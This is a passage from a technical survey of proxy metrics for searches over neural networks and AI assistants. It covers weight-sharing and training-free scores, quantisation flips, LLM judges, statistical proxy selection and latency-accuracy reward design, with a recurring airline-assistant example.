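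Duplicate entries also bias the scores. The 15,625 entries in NAS-Bench-201 describe 6,466 different networks, and some simple ones appear many times. The large network trains on these more often, so they score too high. When Ning and colleagues sampled each distinct network equally often, the share of networks predicted to be in the top 5% that were actually there rose from 21.3% to 46.7%.

### Scores computed without training

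The proxies that need the least computation are scores calculated by passing a small batch of data through a network with random weights. One of them, jacob_cov, measures how differently the untrained network responds to different images. These scores take less than a second per network to calculate.

Their quality varies widely. *ZAPS* (2026) lists 13 simple scores, including the parameter count, whose Spearman correlations with accuracy on NAS-Bench-201 range from −0.27 to 0.78. Spearman's rank correlation also runs from −1 to 1, but usually gives higher values than Kendall's for the same data. In the 2020 comparison by Ning and colleagues, only one of eight training-free scores ranked networks better than the parameter count. In September 2026, *CoRA-NAS* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that no single score could yet reliably beat the parameter count both when candidates differed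 in size and when they differed in structure.

Each score rewards something other than accuracy. The score synflow favours large networks. Several scores borrowed from pruning research add up the gradients of all the weights, so they favour networks without skip connections, whose gradients can grow uncontrollably. The score jacob_cov favours shallow networks and small filters, which cover less of the image at once.

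Training-free scores are more useful for removing bad candidates than for finding the best. Park and colleagues used their own score to rank 10,000 networks designed for phones. The best of the ten networks it scored highest was less accurate than the best of ten picked at random. But on the 423,000 simpler networks, they could discard the lowest-scoring 70% before a search without making the result worse, though discarding 90% did make it worse.

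Adding a little training helps. Yang and colleagues combined five scores, trained about 6% of the candidates for a few passes and used the early results to correct the ranking of all of them. This took about 1% of the compute needed for full training. The Spearman correlation was between 0.715 and 0.946 on four collections of image networks, and even 0.715 was better than the worst result of any other method they compared. However, the approach did poorly on a collection of recurrent language networks.

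### Benchmarks and judges

The airline can test its candidates directly, and the usual proxy for finished models is accuracy on a benchmark. Multiple-choice tests are easy to score because the model only has to pick a letter, but they don't test the longer writing that customers read. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared Llama-2-70B with a 4-bit version. The two scored within one point of each other on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When GPT-4 graded their longer answers, the original scored 7.43 out of 10 and the 4-bit version 7.02, and the researchers found that the 4-bit version followed instructions less reliably. The 13-billion-parameter model scored higher after the same compression, which they attribute to noise in GPT-4's grading, so a drop for a single model is weak evidence on its own. Their own reading of the answers supports the drop for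 the 70B model, but they describe that reading as subjective.

A judge model can grade long answers at scale but has its own biases. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, used a language model to judge whether replies to harmful requests complied, and labelled 800 of the replies by hand. The judge agreed with Kaya on an estimated 78% to 90% of replies, depending on which model wrote them. For one model, Qwen2.5-3B, the judge labelled 21.1% of replies as harmful and Kaya labelled 38.3%. Much of the gap came from replies that the test cut off at 128 tokens. Kaya counted a reply that had clearly begun to comply, while the judge tended to count only replies that already contained the harmful content.

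A consistent bias does not necessarily change which candidate wins. A 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B complied more often than the original under both Kaya's labels and the judge's, but the increase was 19.4 percentage points under Kaya's and 6.2 under the judge's. A search that weighed harm against cost could therefore reach a different decision depending on which labels it used. Routers trained on judges' verdicts also learn the judges' errors.

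### Compression and flips

Compression shows most clearly what an accuracy score can miss, because the compressed model can be compared with the original. *Quantisation* stores a model's weights, and sometimes its intermediate results, in fewer bits. With 4 bits, each weight is rounded to one of 16 values. *Pruning* removes parts of the network, from single weights to whole layers. A search over quantised or pruned versions usually keeps the smallest or fastest one whose average accuracy has barely dropped.

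Suppose a model answers 100 questions before and after compression:

| | Compressed model right | Compressed model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 65 | 5 |
| Original wrong | 5 | 25 |

Both versions score 70%, but 10 answers have changed from right to wrong or back. If r answers out of n become right and w become wrong, then

change in accuracy = (r − w) / n,

flips = (r + w) / n.

The changes cancel in the first formula and add up in the second. The two versions may also have given different wrong answers to some of the 25 questions they both got wrong.

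Dutta and colleagues named these changes *flips*. They applied six quantisation schemes to chat models, mainly from the Llama 2 and Yi families, and compared each result with the 16-bit original. In their main comparison, on seven benchmarks, accuracy changed by no more than 2 points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only one scheme, which stored weights in 8 bits and left the other numbers at 16, caused almost no flips. When they removed layers or individual weights, flips also increased steadily while accuracy barely changed.

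Compressing Llama-2-70B to 4 bits changed 5.0% of its originally right answers on MMLU and 13.2% of its wrong ones. Right answers are harder to change because the model's *margin*, the gap in probability between its first and second choices, is larger when it is right. A wrong answer on a four-option question has only one right option to move to, but enough of the wrong answers moved there to roughly balance the right answers lost.

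Whether flips matter depends on the designer's intent. Accuracy may be enough, as Dutta and colleagues accept, if the airline only wants to solve as many cases as possible and its test closely resembles real conversations. But if staff have checked how the original handles refunds, their checks don't cover the decisions that flipped.

Their count leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another. Including these would raise the count by 20–40% on multiple-choice tests. Most later studies count every changed answer.

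### How many flips come from compression

Some answers change even without compression. Blagojevich and Sunderland measured how many, using two models that choose one option from a fixed list, such as which of 77 requests a bank customer is making. They changed one part of the set-up at a time and counted how many of 2,400 decisions differed.

| Change | 9B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting the server with the same settings | 0–20 | 0–22 |
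| Switching serving software | 6–8 | 13–16 |
| Processing 8 inputs at once instead of 1 | 8 | 15 |
| Using a different kernel for one type of layer | 10 | 14 |
| 8-bit formats | 21–51 | 25–39 |
| 4-bit formats | 139 | 84–136 |

The 4-bit formats clearly changed more decisions than anything else. The milder 8-bit format changed 21 of the smaller model's decisions. The format itself probably caused these changes, because it ran in llama.cpp, where restarting the uncompressed model changed nothing. Restarts changed about as many decisions in the worst case, but that was with a 4-bit format in the server vLLM. Engineers therefore need to measure the noise from restarts separately for each version, and more than once. For one 4-bit version of the larger model, two pairs of restarts differed on 22 decisions and a third pair on four.

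On a larger set of 31,275 questions, a 4-bit format called Q4_K_M made 436 of the 27B model's answers worse and 430 better, a net loss of six. Another 4-bit format, NVFP4, made 762 worse and 560 better, which lowered accuracy by 0.65 points. So flips do not always balance, and formats with the same number of bits can do different amounts of damage. Ranking the four compressed formats by flips gave the same order on both models, but ranking them by change in accuracy did not, partly because three of the four changes were too small to measure on the larger model.

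Very small models can change much more. *One Model, Two Precisions* (Khan and T, 2026) compared 6-bit and 8-bit copies of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The 6-bit copy had an accuracy of 49.8% and the 8-bit copy 49.5%, but they gave different answers to 15.8% of the questions.

The evaluator can be a compressed model too. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) reports that rounding a 7-billion-parameter judge to 4 bits changed 6.37% of its verdicts but shifted its accuracy by only 0.07 points. A search that switched to the 4-bit judge halfway through would score early and late candidates by different standards.

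### Disagreement between device builds

A company that ships one model to several kinds of device usually converts it separately for each. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (Rane, 2026) tested four widely used conversion tools on five models. All 34 standard conversions at full 32-bit precision reproduced every decision of the original model. Many 8-bit conversions of two compact image networks were so inaccurate that any test would catch them. Four 8-bit conversions of other image networks were harder to catch, because their accuracy stayed within a percentage point of the original's even though 2.4% to 4.1% of their decisions changed. One corrected 102 of the original's errors and introduced 114 new ones.

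The tools set their rounding ranges from a sample of 256 images. When Rane repeated that last conversion with a different sample, the two builds disagreed on 3.44% of images, almost as often as either disagreed with the original.

Even the same model file can behave differently on different chips. *Is INT8 Portable?* (Shin, 2026) tested an 8-bit image network on several processors. Two processors that used the same integer kernel agreed on all 1,000 test images. Pairs with different kernels agreed on only 958 to 965, although overall accuracy stayed about the same. This doesn't happen with every network. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) found that a much smaller 8-bit network gave identical outputs on three types of ARM processor, including two that had disagreed on 35 images in Shin's test.

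Shin also found a far worse failure, in which a Qualcomm chip did not apply the file's rounding settings and gave no error message, and accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%. A search that measures accuracy on a workstation would not detect the drop.

### Cheaper ways to detect flips

Counting flips requires running both versions on the same inputs, but it doesn't require many inputs. Flips are concentrated where the original version's margins were small, so Rane picked the 200 images with the smallest margins before converting anything. Each of the 40 image-model conversions that altered at least 0.5% of all decisions changed the decision on at least one of these images, and the exact conversions changed none. On a random set of 200 images, two of the 40 conversions changed no decisions.

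Published reports on compression more often give a divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared two of these across 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. For one prediction, total variation is

TV = ½ Σ |p − q|,

where p and q are the probabilities that the original and the copy give to each possible next token. If the original gives three tokens 50%, 30% and 20%, and the copy gives them 40%, 40% and 20%, the total variation is 0.1. Averaged over many predictions, it was close to the share of predictions in which the most likely token changed. The median ratio between the two was 1.05.

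KL divergence is more common but harder to interpret, because the same value can correspond to very different numbers of flips on different models and texts. When Felicio compared copies across models and texts, the copy with more flips had the better KL score in 11% of cases and the better total variation score in 1%.

Khan and Tiwari (2026) found in *Sirius-Tiamat* that total variation tracked flips well when they rounded a text model's weights but not when they deleted layers. A search that uses both methods should count flips directly.

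### Rare groups

An average gives little weight to small groups. Suppose 2% of the airline's conversations are in Portuguese, and compression lowers their success rate from 80% to 30%. Overall accuracy falls by one percentage point, which is within the run-to-run noise that Jang and colleagues measured.

There is evidence that compression concentrates its damage. Khan and Tiwari cite work by Hooker and colleagues, who found that compressed networks differ from the originals on a narrow subset of examples even when their overall accuracy is the same. Dutta and colleagues cite related studies in which compressed image classifiers became more biased without losing accuracy.

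In 2026, Blagojevich and Sunderland tested a 9B model on customer requests that fit none of the available categories. Its 4-bit versions answered 2.0% to 2.6% of these requests differently from the original model, but only 0.2% of ordinary requests. Some changes corrected errors and others introduced them, so the 4-bit versions were not measurably worse at recognising unusual requests. One of the 8-bit formats was worse, by 0.66 points.

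Rounding the weights of Khan and Tiwari's model to 4 bits also changed more of its decisions on unfamiliar questions. It changed 21.4% of decisions on questions from public benchmarks, compared with 4.3% on questions like those in the training data. Before rounding, the model did little better than guessing on the benchmark questions, so many of its answers there were easy to change. A test set that resembles the training data can still make compression look much safer than it is.

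### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 80% confidence are correct about 80% of the time. The airline would rely on calibration if its assistant passed a conversation to staff whenever its confidence fell below a threshold.

When Khan and Tiwari deleted six layers from their model, only 0.9% of its decisions on familiar questions changed, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 5.9% to 39.2%. The deletion would have appeared almost harmless in a search that measured only decisions. Rescaling all the model's confidences by a single fitted number reduced the gap to 3.6%, so the damage is easy to repair if someone notices it.

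Quantisation seems to do less damage in this respect. Blagojevich and Sunderland had predicted that calibration would deteriorate before accuracy did, but their results did not support this. For their 9B model, the gap was 3.6% before compression and between 3.4% and 3.7% afterwards.

### Safety behaviour

Compression can also change which requests a model refuses. Kaya tested 4-bit versions of three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. On 400 prompts designed to get around safety training, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% before compression and 34.8% afterwards. The compressed model also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so the change was not simply an improvement.

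Qwen2.5-3B showed no significant change on those prompts. But when the test supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, its 4-bit version continued into harmful content more often, by the 6.2 or 19.4 points described above. The third model, Qwen3-4B, did not change significantly in either test.

To find the cause, Kaya altered the rounding error, which is the difference between the original and the 4-bit weights. Shuffling the error or replacing it with random noise of the same size changed behaviour in either direction, and the changes averaged close to zero. Reversing its sign reversed the estimated change in behaviour. The effect therefore depends on the particular pattern of errors, so two 4-bit versions of the same model can behave differently. The Q4_K_M format did not change the behaviour of Llama or Qwen2.5 in the tests where the other 4-bit versions did.

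The measurements usually available to a search would not have revealed the change in refusals. With errors half as large as those of real 4-bit rounding, Llama predicted ordinary text almost as well as before, but its compliance rate had already fallen by 5.8 percentage points. The format that most damaged Qwen2.5's text prediction did not change its behaviour in the second test. Kaya studied only small models, and the direction of the change may differ in larger ones. But neither the number of bits nor the quality of text prediction was a usable proxy for refusals, so a search meant to take refusals into account has to test each compressed version's refusals against the original's.

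## Choosing a proxy metric and testing it

The airline wants to know what share of real customers' problems each candidate would solve. This share is the *aim*, the quantity that a proxy replaces. A live trial would measure it directly, but each trial takes weeks and there are 576 candidates. Replaying test conversations and checking the booking database takes about an hour but needs an answer key. A judge model needs no answer key but is less reliable.

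Engineers therefore have to weigh how well a proxy predicts the aim, how precisely they can measure it and what it costs. *Noise* is variation in a measurement that has nothing to do with the candidate. If an assistant resolves 70% of conversations on average, its score on a set of 200 will typically differ from 70% by about three percentage points. *Sensitivity* is a metric's ability to detect a real difference despite the noise. Testing on more conversations increases sensitivity, but halving the noise takes four times as many. Parameter counts and FLOPs have no noise, but they can still predict speed poorly.

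### Pareto optimal proxy metrics

Online platforms have developed formal methods for choosing proxy metrics. They try out changes in A/B tests, which show the new version to one random group of users and the old version to another. The results that matter most to them, such as how many people still use the service months later, usually change too slowly and too slightly to show up in a test of one or two weeks.

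Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, build a proxy from several faster metrics. They first calculate two numbers for each metric from J past tests:

sensitivity = S / J,

agreement = corr(X, Y).

S is the number of tests in which the metric changed significantly. A change usually counts as significant if it is more than about twice its standard error (the typical size of a chance change). X is the metric's short-term change in each test, and Y is the later change in the long-term metric. Across 70 metrics, the more sensitive ones tended to agree less with the long-term metric. The short-term value of the long-term metric itself agreed best but was the least sensitive.

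The proxy is a weighted average of the metrics' changes:

Z = w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + wₘXₘ,

where the weights are not negative and add up to 1. No single set of weights gives both the highest sensitivity and the highest agreement. The method therefore returns a *Pareto front*, the set of options that cannot be improved on one measure without losing on the other. To find it, Zito and colleagues divide sensitivity into 14 ranges and search each range for the weights with the highest agreement. People then pick one proxy from the front. One aid is the proxy score,

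proxy score = (D − M) / N,

where N is the number of tests in which the long-term metric changed significantly. In D of these the proxy also changed significantly in the same direction, and in M it changed significantly in the opposite direction.

The team fitted the weights on about 300 tests of a large recommendation system, each lasting 30 days. The long-term metric was the number of daily users, averaged over the last seven days. The team evaluated the proxy on more than 500 related tests from the next six months. The proxy changed significantly in 8.5 times as many tests as the short-term number of daily users did. It detected 72% of the significant changes in the long-term metric, compared with about 40% for the short-term number. The team found no errors in the proxy's results in these tests, but found them in fewer than 1% of experiments in other analyses.

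### Choosing a proxy like a portfolio

The best proxy can also depend on the size of the test. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its measured change and the true change in the long-term metric. This works out as

quality = r / √(1 + E/V),

where r is the correlation between the true changes in the two metrics, V is the variance of the proxy's true changes across tests, and E is the variance that noise adds in the test at hand. Doubling the number of users roughly halves E.

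Suppose metric A has r = 0.8 and, with a million users, E/V = 8. Metric B is less relevant but less noisy, with r = 0.5 and E/V = 1.

| Users in the test | Quality of A | Quality of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 16 million | 0.65 | 0.49 |

B is the better proxy in the small test and A in the large one.

To combine several metrics, the method chooses the weights w that maximise

wᵀc / √(wᵀ(V + E)w),

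where c lists each metric's covariance with the long-term metric, and V and E are now matrices that also record how the metrics vary together. Investors maximise a ratio of the same form, the Sharpe ratio, when they compare a portfolio's return with its risk. Here the covariance with the long-term metric takes the place of return, and the variation of the combined proxy takes the place of risk. Two metrics that move together add little to each other, like shares in two similar companies. On the image networks of NAS-Bench-201, for example, FLOPs and parameter counts have a correlation of 0.996, according to *ZAPS*, so a proxy that combined them would count almost the same information twice.

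Tripuraneni and colleagues estimate the true changes, which cannot be observed directly. The measured changes vary because of both real effects and noise. The researchers estimate the noise from differences between users within each test, then use a statistical model to separate it from the real effects. They combined three metrics using 307 A/B tests of a recommendation system and checked the results on tests left out of the fitting. The combined proxy had a proxy score of 0.67, compared with 0.61 for a combination whose weights did not depend on test size. This gain is small, and it may rest on few tests because the score counts only those in which the long-term metric clearly changed. The most sensitive single metric changed significantly in 37% of tests, twice as often as the combined proxy, but its proxy score was only 0.22.

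Removing noise in this way can backfire when the task is to rank proxies. If the same users supply both measurements, a group that happens to contain keen users scores high on both, which inflates the covariance. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) gives an example in which proxy A has a measured covariance of 2.0 with the long-term metric, 1.0 of it from shared noise, and proxy B has 1.2, 0.4 of it from shared noise. Subtracting the noise cuts A's lead from 0.8 to 0.2 but leaves the uncertainty from having few past tests unchanged, so ranking the two proxies equally reliably takes 16 times as many tests.

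In Provenzano's archive of 262 experiments, better proxies tended to share more noise with the long-term metric. In simulations based on that archive, ranking proxies without correction put 82% of pairs in the right order, compared with 64% for the most aggressive correction and 85% for the mildest. The archive's long-term metric was unusually noisy, and Provenzano did not test the full model of Tripuraneni and colleagues. The corrections should help when the long-term metric is measured more precisely or there are many more experiments.

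### What must hold for searches over AI systems

Both formal methods come from product experiments on recommendation systems, and neither paper applies them to a search over models, tools or chips. The formulas are easy to adapt if past candidates replace past A/B tests and test conversations replace users, but the assumptions are harder to meet.

Engineers need to have measured both the proxy and the aim on many past candidates. Zito and colleagues had about 300, but few teams have tested that many assistants with real customers. New candidates must also resemble the old ones, because both methods treat every test as an independent draw from the same distribution. Tripuraneni and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, and a search violates it because each proposal builds on candidates that already scored well on the proxy. Finally, the noise must be mostly random, because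 adding conversations reduces random noise but does not correct a judge that always favours polite endings.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The participants generally agreed that a proxy works well only within one class of experiments, so a proxy fitted on changes to notifications could mislead a team testing changes to content ranking. The report suggests that changes to a chatbot's model or instructions may pose a similar problem.

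There is some direct evidence from language models. Developers often compare training datasets by training a small model on each and ranking the models on a benchmark, in the hope that larger models will rank the same way. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, asked which benchmarks make this reliable. They define

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score,

noise = standard deviation of one model's last few scores during training / their mean.

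The ratio of signal to noise predicted how often the small models' ranking held at 1 billion parameters, with a correlation of 0.79 across benchmarks. Neither quantity predicted this on its own. Engineers can use the ratio to reject noisy benchmarks without training the large models. But it can't detect a benchmark that consistently measures the wrong thing, such as the airline's English-only test.

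### Why a high overall correlation is not enough

Weight-sharing scores can correlate fairly well with accuracy and still misrank the best networks, and the airline's test could fail in the same way. Suppose the airline tests 50 assistants, which score 41%, 42% and so on up to 90%. For the 45 lowest, the success rate with real customers equals the test score exactly. The top tenth looks like this:

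| Test score | 86% | 87% | 88% | 89% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real success rate | 80% | 96% | 92% | 88% | 84% |

The correlation between test score and the share of real cases solved is 0.99 across all 50 assistants but exactly zero among the top five. The search picks the assistant that scored 90% on the test, which solves 84% of real cases, fewer than the assistant that scored 85%. The proxy's errors are at most nine points, which is small compared with the 49-point range of all test scores but larger than the four-point range among the top five.

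All the errors in this example are among the highest proxy scores, but the correlation also falls there when errors are equally common at every score. If the proxy and the aim are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.70, the correlation within the top 10% of proxy scores is only about 0.37.

Researchers have repeatedly found that how well an automatic text score correlates with human ratings depends on which systems are compared. BLEU scores a machine translation by its overlap with a human one. For English–Kazakh, *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) found that its correlation with human ratings dropped from 0.85 to 0.58 without the systems that had unusual human ratings. On two collections of summaries, *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020) found that correlations fell as the comparison narrowed to the best systems, and became negative for the smallest groups.

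Language-model judges have the same weakness. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* that popular automatic rankings of chat models correlate at about 0.95 with rankings from human votes. But agreement fell sharply when they compared only models of similar quality, which is usually the comparison a developer needs.

The drop is common but not universal. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a method for scoring AI-written reports, checked its rankings on the 12 of 59 systems that their developers considered most important. For most versions of the method, the correlation was higher on the 12 than on all 59. Engineers, including chip designers who judge a layout by its estimated wire length, therefore have to measure agreement among the top candidates for their own proxy.

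### Predicting the aim and causing it

A proxy can predict the aim without causing it. Suppose that existing assistants which look up the airline's policy more often also solve more problems, but only because stronger models do both. A search that rewards look-ups may then find an assistant that opens the same page ten times per conversation without solving more problems.

Sigerson and colleagues describe a similar case. A platform might find in past experiments that changes which raised engagement after 7 days also raised it after 60. If a team then raised the 7-day figure by notifying users every 7 days, that figure would no longer be a useful guide to engagement after 60 days.

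Sometimes the proxy and the aim move in opposite directions. Facebook gave some users a feed with fewer quality signals, such as the one against clickbait. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. Most of the workshop's participants considered such reversals rare. In 200 tests at Netflix, decisions based on the first two weeks would have matched the decisions after two months 95% of the time.

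*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) sets out two assumptions behind the standard way of predicting long-term effects from short-term ones. *Surrogacy* means that once you know the proxy's value, learning which version produced it gives you no further information about the aim. *Comparability* means that the relationship between proxy and aim is the same in the new setting as in the old data. Even a proxy that affects the aim can fail surrogacy. Reading the policy may prevent wrong refunds, but two assistants that read it equally often can differ in whether they follow it.

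Engineers can check for a causal link by deliberately changing the proxy. The airline could tell one assistant to look up the policy twice as often, without changing anything else, and then see whether that assistant solves more problems.

### Testing a proxy before the search

Testing a proxy starts with measuring the proxy and the true objective on a sample of candidates. The airline might give 20 assistants a live trial, chosen to cover the whole range of proxy scores. Twenty is enough to show that a proxy is useless, but too few to measure a good proxy's correlation precisely. If the correlation in the sample is 0.7, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.37 to 0.87.

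The two measurements should come from different conversations, because a lucky run would otherwise raise both. When Provenzano tested a method for ranking proxies, the ranking's correlation with the proxies' measured payoffs was 0.56 when the same customers supplied both the proxy's decisions and the payoffs, and 0.25 when separate customers did.

The sample should include candidates that the search produces. Engineers can run a short trial search on the proxy and measure how well the top-scoring candidates achieve the actual aim. Random candidates are a poor substitute, especially in a search over programs, where almost none of them would resemble what the search eventually finds.

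The next check is how well the proxy identifies the top candidates. *NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero* (2022) suggests two measures that may suit architecture searches better than an overall correlation. Precision@K is the share of the proxy's top K candidates that are also in the true top K. BestRanking@K is the true rank of the best candidate among the proxy's top K. In the example with 50 assistants, the proxy's top five include the best one, so the proxy is good enough to choose five for a live trial but not to choose the winner.

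Gao and colleagues use a version of Kendall's correlation that counts only pairs whose human ratings are close, but not too close for the human votes to separate. If the proxy disagrees with the human ratings on pairs closer than that, it isn't necessarily wrong. The airline should also repeat the comparison for small groups such as Portuguese speakers. *PROXIMA* (2026) proposes an audit that looks for groups in which a proxy fails.

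### Testing it during the search

A proxy that passes these checks can still fail later, when the search reaches candidates unlike those in the sample. Zito and colleagues refit theirs every five to six months. An automated search can move as far in a day, so engineers should schedule checks by what the search has changed. A new check is useful when proxy scores rise above any in the original sample, or when the leading candidates use a tool or chip that the sample did not include.

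At each check, engineers measure how well the current best candidate and an earlier one achieve the actual aim. If the test score has risen from 70% to 80% but success with real customers has risen only from 68% to 69%, the proxy has probably stopped tracking that aim in this region of the search space. Engineers then need to refit or replace the proxy before the search continues.

People who run a search should also measure the aim on a few candidates that the search rejected. Sigerson and colleagues point out that platforms usually stop bad experiments early, so they have little evidence on whether their proxies score failures correctly. A search has the same problem, because it can discard a good candidate with a low proxy score without anyone measuring the aim.

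The results of live trials can also help choose the final system. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, derives a method for Netflix's A/B tests that combines the two measurements as

blend = a × P + (1 − a) × Y,

where P is the measured change in the proxy, Y is the measured change in the aim, and a is between 0 and 1. The best value of a is higher for better proxies and falls towards zero as the test grows. After 50 live conversations per assistant, the airline would still rely mostly on a good proxy. After 50,000, it could almost ignore the proxy and choose by the live results.

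## Combining accuracy, latency and cost in one objective

Even with good measures of accuracy, latency and cost, the airline needs a rule for comparing an assistant that is better on one measure with one that is better on another. *Scalarisation* combines the measures into one score, so that a program can pick the best assistant. Without it, the program can only return a set of good compromises for a person to choose from.

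### Weighted sums

The simplest score subtracts a fixed amount for each second and each cent:

score = accuracy − a × latency − b × cost.

Suppose four of the airline's assistants cost the same, so that only accuracy and latency matter. Assistant A is the one without booking tools, which passes the 45% of test conversations where the right outcome is to change nothing. The last three columns give the scores when each second of latency counts the same as losing 10, 13 or 16 percentage points of accuracy.

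| Assistant | Accuracy | Latency | a = 10 | a = 13 | a = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 0.5 s | 40 | 38.5 | 37 |
| B | 60% | 1.5 s | 45 | 40.5 | 36 |
| C | 64% | 2.0 s | 44 | 38 | 32 |
| D | 78% | 3.0 s | 48 | 39 | 30 |

D wins at the lowest weight, B at the middle one and A at the highest. In a weighted sum, speed can make up for any loss of accuracy, so an assistant that cannot change a booking can score higher than one that solves 78% of cases.

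C does not win under any weight, because it beats B only if the penalty per second is less than 8 points, and D only if it is more than 14. Yet C would be the best choice for an airline that wants replies within two seconds. *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Karl, Pielok and colleagues, 2022) explains that a weighted sum cannot reach candidates on a non-convex part of the Pareto front. C is on such a part, since it lies below the straight line from B to D. If the whole front curves inwards, only the candidates at its two ends can win, as *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) points out.

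The Tchebycheff method avoids this problem. It takes the best value that any candidate reaches on each measure, calculates how far each candidate falls short of it, and minimises the largest weighted shortfall. The best values here are 78% and 0.5 seconds. At 10 points per second, C falls short by 14 points on accuracy and 15 on latency, so its largest shortfall is 15. The largest shortfalls for B, D and A are 18, 25 and 33, so the method selects C. With suitable weights, the method can select any candidate on the front, but someone still has to choose the weights.

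### MnasNet's weighted product

*MnasNet* (2018) describes a Google search for image networks that run on phones. It measured latency on real phones and combined it with accuracy in a product:

reward = accuracy × (latency / T)ʷ,

where T is the target latency and w is a negative number that sets how much latency matters. The table compares two networks for a target of 80 ms.

| Network | w = −0.07 | w = −0.05 |
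|---|---|---|
| 75% accuracy, 80 ms | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 76% accuracy, 100 ms | 0.748 | 0.752 |

The first network scores higher with an exponent of −0.07 and the second with −0.05, and the ranking switches at about −0.059. Whoever sets the exponent is therefore judging whether one more correct answer in a hundred is worth an extra 20 ms to users, even though the exponent looks like a tuning constant.

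The usual setting of −0.07 did not come from users. The *MnasNet* team had observed that doubling the latency typically raised accuracy by about 5% in relative terms. They chose w so that both versions would get about the same reward:

1.05 × 2ʷ = 1, which gives w ≈ −0.07.

This exponent reflects what networks could achieve at the time. It suited the team's aim of finding several good compromises in one search. They published three networks from the same search, with accuracies of 75.2%, 75.6% and 76.7% and latencies of 78, 84 and 103 ms. With the team's target of 75 ms, the formula gives all three a reward of 0.750. A person can choose between them, but if a program automatically deploys the network with the highest reward, a difference in the fourth decimal place determines the latency users get.

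The target T has no effect on the ranking, because changing it multiplies every reward by the same factor. The same network scores highest whether the target is 40 ms or 80 ms, and only w affects how fast that network is. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum, so it can miss some good compromises, as the weighted sum does.

### Hard limits and penalties around a target

A hard limit is easier to explain to a customer:

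maximise accuracy, subject to latency ≤ T.

The airline's search picks D when the limit is three seconds, but lowering the limit to 2.9 seconds makes it pick C, and accuracy drops from 78% to 64%. Under this rule, being faster than the limit brings no benefit, and missing it by 0.01 seconds counts the same as missing it by a minute.

Some searches learn from the reward of every candidate they try, including those that break the limit. *MnasNet* therefore offered a second version of its reward, which equals the accuracy when latency is within the target T, and the accuracy multiplied by T / latency when it is above. With a target of 80 ms, the network with 76% accuracy at 100 ms would get 0.608.

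Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, found practical problems with both versions. They were building TuNAS, a search that scores candidates with shared weights, and wanted the best network at a given latency. With the original reward, they had to run the search with seven exponents, from −0.03 to −0.09, to reliably get a network near the target latency. They had to tune the exponent again whenever they changed the search space or the details of the algorithm, so each result took seven searches instead of one.

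The second version failed for a different reason. The part of TuNAS that proposes networks learns a probability for each design choice and samples networks from those probabilities. If exceeding the latency target brings a heavy penalty, it can avoid the penalty by sampling networks with latencies well below the target. When the target was about 85 ms, it sampled networks at about 75 ms, which were less accurate than the target allowed.

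Their replacement penalises distance from the target in both directions:

reward = accuracy + β × |latency / T − 1|,

where β is negative. With a target of 84 ms, repeated searches now returned networks at 84.1 ms on average, compared with 79.5 ms for the original reward. The latencies also varied much less between searches. Test accuracy was 75.0% with the new reward and 74.8% with the old, a difference within the variation between runs. The new reward gave control over latency at a seventh of the cost, but no clear improvement in the networks.

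It also rests on an assumption, stated by Bender and colleagues, that larger models are usually more accurate. If so, a network well below the latency target could probably use the spare time to become more accurate. Where the assumption fails, the reward can favour a network that is both slower and less accurate. With β = −0.1 and a target of 80 ms, a network with 75% accuracy at 60 ms gets a reward of 0.725, while one with 74% accuracy at 80 ms gets 0.740. A search could raise the first network's reward by adding useless computation.

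The assumption is reasonable for image networks from one search space, but much less safe for the airline, whose candidates come from different model families. A more expensive candidate can solve fewer tasks, as DeepSeek R1 did compared with DeepSeek V3. The airline should therefore penalise only latency above its limit.

### Rejecting candidates that break the limit

Penalties can also steer a search away from the best candidate within the limit. *TabNAS* (Yang, Bender and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a small example, a network whose two hidden layers can each have two, three or four units. The best network within the limit of 25 parameters has four units in the first layer and two in the second.

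The search learns the two layer sizes separately. When it tries four units in the first layer, two of the three options for the second layer break the limit, so that choice usually incurs a penalty. The search soon stops trying four units and never finds the best network, which has four units in its first layer. A weaker penalty didn't solve the problem, because the search then chose a network that broke the limit.

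The same thing happened on Criteo, a large advertising dataset. The search with TuNAS's reward repeatedly chose layers of 32, 64 and 96 units, although layers of 32, 144 and 24 units predicted better with slightly fewer parameters. The search has trouble finding a wide layer next to a narrow one, because wide layers often exceed the limit and narrow layers usually predict poorly when evaluated separately.

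TabNAS instead discards any network that breaks the limit and learns nothing from it. Discarding candidates would by itself bias what the search learns, so for the remaining networks TabNAS replaces the probability of sampling network y with

P(y) / P(the sampled network is within the limit).

With this correction, the search found the best network in both cases. TuNAS's reward did equally well on Aloi, another dataset, where a narrow layer brought no advantage.

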